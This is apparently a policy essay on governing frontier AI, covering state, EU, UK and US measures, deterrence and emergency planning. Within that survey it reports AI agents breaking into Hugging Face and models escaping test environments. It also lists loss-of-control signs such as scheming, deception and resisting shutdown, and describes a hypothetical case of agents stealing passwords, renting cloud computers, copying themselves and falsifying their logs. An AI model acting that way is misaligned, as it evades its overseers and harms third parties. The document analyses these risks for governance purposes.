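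California's SB 53 covers models that a developer uses only internally, which the EU AI Act may not. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before they go on the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. A company that used its strongest model solely to build the next one could argue that the Act did not apply to that model. SB 53 applies as soon as training begins. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

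SB 53 has a gap in its definition of a reportable incident. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, it counts only if the model deceived its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI system that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not meet that definition, although regulators would want to know about it.

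### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards and that the attack was a foreseeable result (*Los Angeles Times*, "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", November 2026).

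Foreseeability matters because courts generally hold people responsible for harm they should have expected and could reasonably have prevented. OpenAI did not instruct its agents to attack Hugging Face. If a court still decides that a careful developer would have anticipated the attack, other developers will have reason to improve their containment even where no statute requires it. Developers' published safety frameworks could also become evidence of what they knew. If California loses, legislatures that want developers to pay for such harm will probably have to pass laws requiring it.

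The suit is a fairly easy test of liability, since everyone knows whose agents caused the damage and the company can afford to pay. A victory for California would show that existing law can hold a developer liable when its system acts without instructions. It wouldn't solve the problem of damage that exceeds a developer's entire value, and a final judgment could take years.

### Building an international layer

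Supporters of this approach expect common methods to spread before common obligations do. Several governments now have institutes that test frontier models. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), other countries became interested in working with Britain's AI Security Institute after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at a meeting of the institutes in July. If the institutes test in the same way, a government could use another country's results without repeating all the work, and negotiators of a later treaty would have measurements that all sides understand.

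The Council of Europe's AI convention would add legal obligations once it has the four further ratifications it needs. Its parties must adopt measures to identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether some uses warrant a moratorium or a ban, but each party decides for itself, and the convention does not require any of them to impose one.

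The United Nations has concentrated on building agreement about the evidence. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research every year but does not recommend policies. The dialogue brings governments together with companies, academics and campaigners. Its first two meetings were scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules, and both must exclude military AI from their work. Even so, the United States, home to the leading AI companies, voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

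Britain wants a political agreement among the large economies. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the country as an "honest broker" between the United States, China and the EU, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. Britain will preside over the G20, a forum of major economies, in 2027. On 30 November Burnham proposed that its members adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists four guardrails for it:

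- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Existing laws contain much of the second guardrail and parts of the third. In the EU, for example, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. The first guardrail is far more difficult, as Burnham's advisers had just told him.

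The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the government published the letter the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the Institute as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The Institute found no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. It was "highly uncertain" but thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

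*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, also wrote in their letter that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They were particularly concerned about companies using AI to build more AI. OpenAI, for instance, estimated that its research agents' work in September was worth about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding their shares in the company.

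This is a problem for anyone who relies on standards. A building code works because engineers know how to make a building that stands up, and the code requires everyone to do it. A regulator can require an AI company to use the best available safety techniques, but if these are inadequate, the company could comply fully and still build something dangerous. The Institute's warning therefore supports both Burnham's call for urgent action and the view that the only adequate rule for the most capable systems would be not to build them yet.

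Supporters can reply that standards help establish when this point has arrived. A rule might require a developer to show that it can control a system, and forbid the developer to continue if it cannot. The EU's Code comes close to this by requiring signatories not to proceed while risks are unacceptable. The compact, as Burnham has described it, does not specify what should happen to a developer that fails the test.

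The compact's legal form is also undecided. G20 declarations are soft law, and members adopt them by consensus, so the United States and China can each veto the wording. President Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX". Britain has no statute like those in the table. After the July break-in, a letter on the UK Parliament's website asked the government whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Burnham would have a stronger case abroad if Britain had already made the proposed guardrails compulsory.

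### Can rules about disclosure stop a dangerous project?

Neither California nor New York requires a company to get permission before training or releasing a model. A developer can write a lax safety framework, publish it, follow it and remain within the law. The New York legislature's original bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments that aligned the bill with California's law removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent.

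The EU can go further than the states by ordering a model off the European market. Such an order would seriously hurt a company that sells access over the internet, but it would achieve much less against a model whose weights people had already downloaded, because nobody can recall all the copies. It would also come too late if the danger arose inside the company before release.

Regulators may not learn of a problem in time. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the July break-in from a company's blog post. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that size can question companies and commission some tests, but it can hardly follow every large training run.

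Defenders of disclosure reply that before SB 53 a company could quietly abandon a safety promise, but now it breaks the law if it ignores its own published framework. Employees who report this have legal protection. Disclosure also gives legislators the information they would need to write stricter rules. Even the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would begin with tracking and notification, and would need national authorities able to carry them out.

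These replies are convincing if a company is careless or has commercial reasons to cut corners, since publicity and lawsuits can make caution cheaper than negligence. They are weaker if the company's leaders sincerely believe their project is safe. The company would then report in good faith that it is safe, and a regulator without the power to stop the project could do little more than disagree.

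### Moving away, and the pull of large markets

A country with strict rules may drive developers abroad and lose both the industry and any influence over it. This worry is stronger for AI than for mining or chemicals, because a company can rent computing power in another country and its researchers can work almost anywhere.

The usual answer is that a company can move its offices more easily than it can give up its customers. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the Act's duties apply to a provider that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based. American states have similar but smaller leverage. A company that moved from San Francisco to Texas would probably still have to obey SB 53 if it kept doing business in California, unless the federal government succeeds in overriding state AI laws.

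Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the wider influence of European rules the "Brussels effect". In her 2020 book of that name, she argues that a large market with strict rules and capable regulators can set standards for the world when companies find it cheaper to make one product for everyone than a separate version for each market. Safety testing of AI models fits this description quite well. A developer trains a frontier model at enormous cost and tests it mostly before release, so the tests it does to meet European rules also cover users elsewhere.

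Developers can treat regions differently more easily when they release a model than when they train it. They have delayed AI products in Europe or not released them there. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld a model that could process images. Meta also refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. A company can therefore train a model without following European rules and not offer it in Europe.

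The leverage also weakens when a company expects to gain more from breaking the rules than it could lose in fines or sales. Suppose the company with a turnover of $50 billion earns a fifth of it in the EU. Leaving would cost it $10 billion a year in sales, far more than the maximum fine of $1.5 billion, so it would normally stay and comply. But if its leaders thought that being first to superintelligence was worth trillions, neither loss would deter them. Market access has the most influence over companies that want to sell ordinary products, much less over a company or government racing for a decisive advantage, and none over a secret military project.

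### Can step-by-step rules keep up?

The EU first proposed its AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. In that time, AI went from producing clumsy text to doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, said that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments kept her awake at night. Burnham hopes to have his compact at the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, but he has admitted that the world cannot wait until then.

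Compute thresholds also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a developer could match a model at California's threshold with a tenth of the compute after about two years, and the new model would fall outside the state's law. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature still has to pass them. The EU can act faster because the Commission can change the threshold itself or designate an individual model.

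Rules do not always get stricter as evidence accumulates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July that amended the AI Act to make it simpler to apply, postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. It kept the duties for frontier models, but the change shows that companies and governments can use the same flexibility to loosen a law. New York's amendments are another example. A treaty is harder to change in either direction.

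Supporters point out that governments can move quickly once they have a model to copy. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act less than three months after California adopted SB 53. A regulator that already has staff, legal powers and a list of the companies concerned can also respond to a new danger much faster than one a legislature has yet to create. The AI Office sent its first questions three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the answers. These are good arguments for passing even imperfect laws early.

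The case for national regulation still assumes there will be time to improve the rules. If AI becomes more dangerous over a decade, with serious but limited accidents along the way, legislators can learn from each one and could turn disclosure rules into licensing requirements. But the Institute warned, in a letter quoted by The Straits Times, that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". If that happens before legislators have had time to learn, governments will have to rely largely on the laws and institutions they have already built.

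## The case for voluntary commitments, resilience and deterrence

Some people who take AI risk seriously doubt that new binding rules are the best response. The US government and several AI companies prefer to agree on precautions between themselves. Some researchers expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to adapt, and would rather work on absorbing damage than on restricting the technology. A few security strategists think fear of sabotage will stop any country from using AI to dominate the others. These views rest on different assumptions, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

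### Working with companies instead of regulating them

One argument for cooperation is that AI companies know their own models best and can change their practices faster than a legislature can pass a law. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that a Commerce Department centre already tests frontier models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the centre access since 2024, though no law requires them to. If every developer shared its most capable new models a few weeks early, the government could look for threats and respond through existing channels. The institute's deeper objection to licensing is that if one administration creates a choke point for good reasons, a later one will inherit it and use it as a tool of power.

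President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, follows this approach on paper. It came two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web, but the White House scrapped it in May.

Under the order, security agencies run classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose and which may get the model well before the public does. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.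 Its threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that deceived its developers, would not qualify on those grounds.

The administration has also tried to stop the states from regulating. In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, it told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws it considers onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

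### How voluntary review came to resemble licensing

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the result a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the version Anthropic had released to the public. Anthropic had to withdraw public access altogether.

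Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, calls the outcome "de facto licensing" in the title of a 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*. He gives his reasons in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, other developers have good reason to treat the government's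 requests as orders. Conner concludes that the system works like a licence, although Congress never authorised one.

People with different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation generally favours less regulation than Conner's centre, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto regime of involuntary preapproval. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the process as "almost vibes-based".

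Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that a compulsory permit scheme would have needed a statute, and that without one the courts would have blocked it at once. An informal request gives a court much less to review. The government gained much of the practical power of a licensing authority without the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that usually come with a licence.

Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts, so outsiders cannot easily tell a safety decision from retaliation. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He also asks whether the secret framework prevents companies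 from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, can test a new model only if the developer gives it access.

The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes having government-funded research centres check the tests and publishing the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This smaller change would make reviews more reliable, but a developer would still not know what happens if it refuses one.

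The government stopped a release within days during the summer, which answers one criticism of voluntary review, that the government could not do so. The summer's events also undermine the main argument for keeping the system voluntary, because the choke point that the James Madison Institute feared now exists, with fewer safeguards than a statute would probably have provided.

### The September accord

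On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

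- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including biological, chemical and cyber risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

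The structure is sensible and similar to how banks organise their risk management. It also responds to real failures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

The White House's accord with the AI industry creates no new legal duties. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, while his vice president praised the policy of working with companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

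Voluntary commitments lack the government penalties that back bank supervision. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. He added that Amodei's worries had not led Anthropic to delay its sale of shares to the public. Scientists have occasionally restrained their own research, as genetic engineers did in the 1970s, but they did not have to satisfy shareholders on this scale.

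State law could give the accord some force. If a company includes the four layers in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California can fine it for ignoring them. The federal campaign against state AI laws could therefore remove one of the few ways to enforce the president's own agreement.

Some signatories now want more than the accord. In November Amodei outlined a possible federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

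### Limits on how capable AI may become

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared, evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They think developers should pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested measuring progress by perplexity.

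Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each word (or part of a word) that might come next. Its *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave every correct word a probability of one eighth, its loss would be about 2.08 and its perplexity 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum that developers agree not to go below.

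Unlike compute, perplexity reflects some of the gains developers make from better algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki published OpenAI's own perplexity figures, although they would show competitors where the company stood.

Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's equivalent figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he listed serious drawbacks to using perplexity. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns through trial and reward to solve scientific problems or write code. It therefore misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity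 would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

This loophole could be large. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of abilities rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same is true of the leading closed models, even a complete freeze on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, so two years of ordinary progress would take just under four. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models, and companies facing a cap would probably put more effort into the second stage than they do today.

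In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's article, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh on the second principle, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards could stop a company whose safeguards failed. It is fairer about the first, since a company that sets its own evolving limit can also raise it. Companies that set a limit jointly face another problem, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, so voluntary pacing may need a change in the law before it can begin.

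### Washington's position at the G20

The United States has also promoted light regulation abroad. Before G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, a White House official said the country would press other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). The ministers agreed on a statement, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The statement warned against overly strict rules for emerging technologies such as AI, according to RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*.

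Despite the consensus, China's deputy commerce minister disagreed with the American position at the same meeting and called for a global system of AI governance, with the United Nations as the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). The American position protects national sovereignty by letting each country choose its own rules. This approach works for harms that stay within a country's borders, but it offers little to a country harmed by another's mistakes and will make the Manchester Compact harder to negotiate.

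### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that governments need extraordinary measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They use "normal" to mean that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies, and they do not deny that it will be important or sometimes harmful.

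Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people often treat as one: inventing a better AI method, building a useful product with it, getting people to try the product, and reorganising work around it. Each happens at its own speed, and the last is the slowest. Factory owners took about forty years to gain the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Where mistakes are dangerous, caution slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an AI tool for detecting sepsis that American hospitals adopted and that turned out to miss two thirds of cases.

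They also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI system can do damage only with the access people give it, and engineers already know how to limit access, monitor behaviour and shut down a faulty machine. Competition and regulation should give companies reasons to use these methods. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider a catastrophic loss of control speculative and worry more about accidents, misuse, inequality and the concentration of power.

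Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue for resilience. No developer can make a model that is impossible to misuse, because the same request may be harmless or criminal depending on who makes it. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for instance, cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. The better defence is often outside the model, in email filters and banks' checks on unusual payments. Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few licensed companies, which they think would fail and would create single points of failure. They accept many disclosure rules, so their position is closer to SB 53 than to the White House's.

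### Which premises have held up

The claim about slow adoption has held up fairly well outside the AI industry. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cited a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The same survey team put the share at 5.7 percent in August 2025. Use has grown fast but is still far from reorganising the economy. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is only a rough guide to current use.

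Their view of progress in AI itself looks much weaker. They expected bottlenecks to keep AI from rapidly accelerating its own development. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He has a commercial interest in making his products sound powerful, but he was arguing for his own company and its rivals to slow down. OpenAI's estimate that its research agents did work worth about twice its researchers' pay also suggests that AI is speeding up its own development.

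These two findings are consistent, because an AI laboratory can use a new model in its own research without persuading a hospital, retraining a workforce or waiting for a regulator. The bottlenecks that slow adoption in other industries are weakest in AI development, the one industry where fast adoption speeds up everything else.

Slow adoption also protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, before anyone had put them to work in the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call this an ordinary security failure, since better isolation might have contained the agents. But three leading companies had such failures within months, which makes it harder to assume that competition will lead developers to use controls that engineers already know. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm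 of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the dispute in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with several forecasters who expect superintelligence soon. They agreed that AI able to match people at essentially everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Both sides also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research. The remaining disagreement is largely about timing, and the evidence from 2026 favours the forecasters.

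Resilience is still worth paying for under either view. The June order includes a good example, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies find software vulnerabilities, decide which are most urgent and distribute repairs. However, slow adoption delays defenders too. The order tells federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, help they would probably not need if they adopted new technology quickly. An attacker needs to find only one institution without those tools. Resilience also has a limit, since it can help a society recover from a disabled power grid but not from human extinction.

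### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang do expect superintelligence to upset the balance of power, but they would rely on deterrence to manage it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Their reasoning goes as follows:

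1. One state comes close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, perhaps by handing AI research over to AI systems.
2. Its rivals expect to suffer either way. If the project succeeds, they are at its mercy, and if its makers lose control, everyone is in danger.
3. The rivals therefore prepare to disable the project. They can begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.
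4. The first state foresees this and concludes that its bid would fail.
5. It holds back, and the others hold back for the same reason.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this roughly describes the situation the great powers are already in, so nobody has to negotiate to create it. They think governments should make it more stable, keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists, and build up their own industries so they don't depend on a rival.

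Under MAIM, sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a state, because losing a data centre is a small loss compared with the potential gain from world domination. Suppose a successful bid is worth 10 points to a state, and a sabotaged one loses it 2 points in money and equipment. If *p* is the chance that sabotage works, the state expects 10(1 − *p*) − 2*p* points, which is below zero only when *p* exceeds 83 percent. If failure instead meant nuclear destruction, a loss of 1,000 points, a 1 percent chance of it would be enough to deter the state. Sabotage can also be less reliable if leaders are afraid of their own project. If that fear reduces the value of success to 2 points, sabotage needs to work only a little more than half the time.

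To deter a bid for AI dominance, a rival has to notice it before it succeeds. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect spies and hackers to learn a good deal about what happens inside them. But AI has been taking over AI research gradually, with no single event as unmistakable as a missile launch to show a rival that a line has been crossed. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise this problem in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025).

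*Superintelligence Strategy* offers two remedies. Governments can tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, and AI systems might one day inspect a rival's project and confirm that it is within agreed limits without revealing its secrets. The first would be useful now, and the US and China could try it in their regular talks. The second would make MAIM more like a treaty, because a state would have to let the AI inspector in.

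**Striking in time.** Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that even a tenfold acceleration of research would compress a decade of AI progress into a year. At that speed, a rival that took two months to confirm its suspicions before striking an AI project would give the project twenty months of ordinary progress. They argue that data centres are still easy targets, and that hardening them or moving them underground would take years and be expensive.

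An attacker could probably destroy a data centre, but it is less clear that this would end an AI project. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer can recover faster in some ways, since it can keep copies of a model's weights in several places and its researchers will remember what they learned. Sabotage would more likely delay the project by months than stop it permanently, and the attacker would have to be willing to do it again.

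**Avoiding escalation.** Schmidt and his co-authors want governments to agree on a ladder of responses, so that a state under suspicion would face covert sabotage long before missile strikes. They would also build large data centres far from cities, to spare civilians if the centres were attacked. These precautions would help, but covert action conflicts with deterrence. If a state cannot tell that sabotage caused its training run to fail, it learns nothing about its rival's resolve. If it can tell, its leaders will be under pressure to retaliate, possibly against the rival's data centres.

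AI systems could also start such an exchange by accident. If the July break-in had hit a Chinese laboratory instead of Hugging Face, an American company, officials in Beijing might have mistaken it for the first step in an escalation.

The case for deterrence is strongest when a single state tries to leap far ahead. It is much weaker when two states advance at the same pace, because neither then has a reason to attack the other. Both could go on building more powerful systems, each reassured by watching its rival closely, until one of them lost control of a system.

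## The case for preparing governments for an AI emergency

Governments use treaties, safety laws and threats of sabotage to prevent a catastrophe. Supporters of emergency planning want them to also decide now what they would do if prevention failed. The idea appeals to people who agree on little else about AI. Zhang and colleagues note that in September 2024 an international group of experts, including the Chinese scholars Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, called on governments to create institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a similar request of the US government but warns against burdensome regulation.

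### Why plan for failure

Prevention could fail in several ways. Laws bind only the companies a government can reach, and treaties bind only their members. Britain's AI Security Institute also warned that current safety techniques may not be adequate for much more capable systems.

Institutions also take far longer to build than an emergency is likely to last. The EU took more than five years to go from proposing its AI Act to enforcing it against frontier models, while officials facing runaway software might have only a couple of days. If they had not already settled who may order a data centre to disconnect, they would have to work that out during the emergency.

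Preparation also requires less agreement about the odds than a ban does. Suppose a plan, with staff and exercises, costs $50 million a year and would reduce the damage from a $1 trillion disaster by 5 percent, or $50 billion. The plan is worth funding if the yearly chance of disaster is above one in a thousand. Someone who puts the chance at one in 200 and someone who puts it at one in five could both vote for that budget. Someone who puts it at one in a million would have no reason to, and the calculation assumes that the plan would work.

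### The parts of a plan

A hypothetical incident shows what an emergency plan has to cover. On a Friday evening, an engineer at an American AI company finds that some of the company's research agents have been renting computers from cloud providers in Ohio, Ireland and Singapore, using passwords they took from customers. Fifty copies of its model are running on those machines. The agents have edited their activity logs, and nobody knows what the copies are doing.

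The engineer first needs a list of warning signs, to recognise that this is more than a billing error. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which work out in advance what an enemy would do before attacking and then watch for it. They propose seven signs:

- scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend
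- manipulating vulnerable users or the system's own operators
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring computers, access or other resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, after appearing to learn the right one in training
- drifting gradually away from safe behaviour.

The invented agents show at least two of these, since they have stolen access and falsified their logs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found evidence of all seven in existing systems, much of it from experiments. But Somani and colleagues warn that developers do most of the monitoring themselves, with few outside checks, and that a model may behave differently during tests. They recommend that governments track compute, which might have revealed the rented machines before Friday.

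Next, someone has to decide whether this is an emergency. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, warning signs appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 2, they appear in isolated cases in real use, and at level 3, in a consistent pattern. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, controls have failed and corrections do not work.

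The July break-in at Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, which suggests level 1, but they attacked a real company, which is closer to level 4. The scale is also more useful for judging how worried a government should be in general than for deciding when officials should act. A better trigger would be something an engineer can observe, such as copies of a model running on computers that its developer cannot switch off.

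A threshold can also be too low. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 defined a loss-of-control scenario to include an AI system behaving contrary to human instructions. Read literally, that definition could cover a chatbot that answers in English when told to answer in French.

If the fifty copies doubled every six hours and could find enough computers to run on, there would be 800 after one day and more than 200,000 after three. The American state laws give developers at least a day to report an incident, so a government that waited for the compulsory report might face a much larger problem by the time it responded.

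In the invented case, the company calls Washington on Saturday morning. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) understands the model, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency handles cyberattacks, and the FBI investigates stolen passwords. With a plan, officials would know which of them leads. CNAS recommends CAISI as the lead agency for AI risks. Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London, proposes giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in crises. These bodies have the technical knowledge, but companies may be less frank with a testing institute that can also restrict their business.

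The official in charge now wants the cloud providers to suspend the accounts and hand over their records. One provider hesitates because a hospital uses the same account. Without a legal power to order the suspension, the official can only ask. Chatham House wants governments to prepare powers to demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions on AI systems and contact other countries. Defined conditions would activate these powers automatically, and courts and transparency rules would limit them. These limits matter because governments have abused emergency powers before.

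The measures needed to contain the copies depend partly on the kind of incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes an AI that works against its operators from an accident, such as many systems interacting too fast for people to follow. For accidents, it recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If an AI adapts to the response, officials need to authorise measures and escalate them step by step.

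| Severity | AI works against its operators | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating affected machines, using other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, sealed-off environments, human approval at set points |
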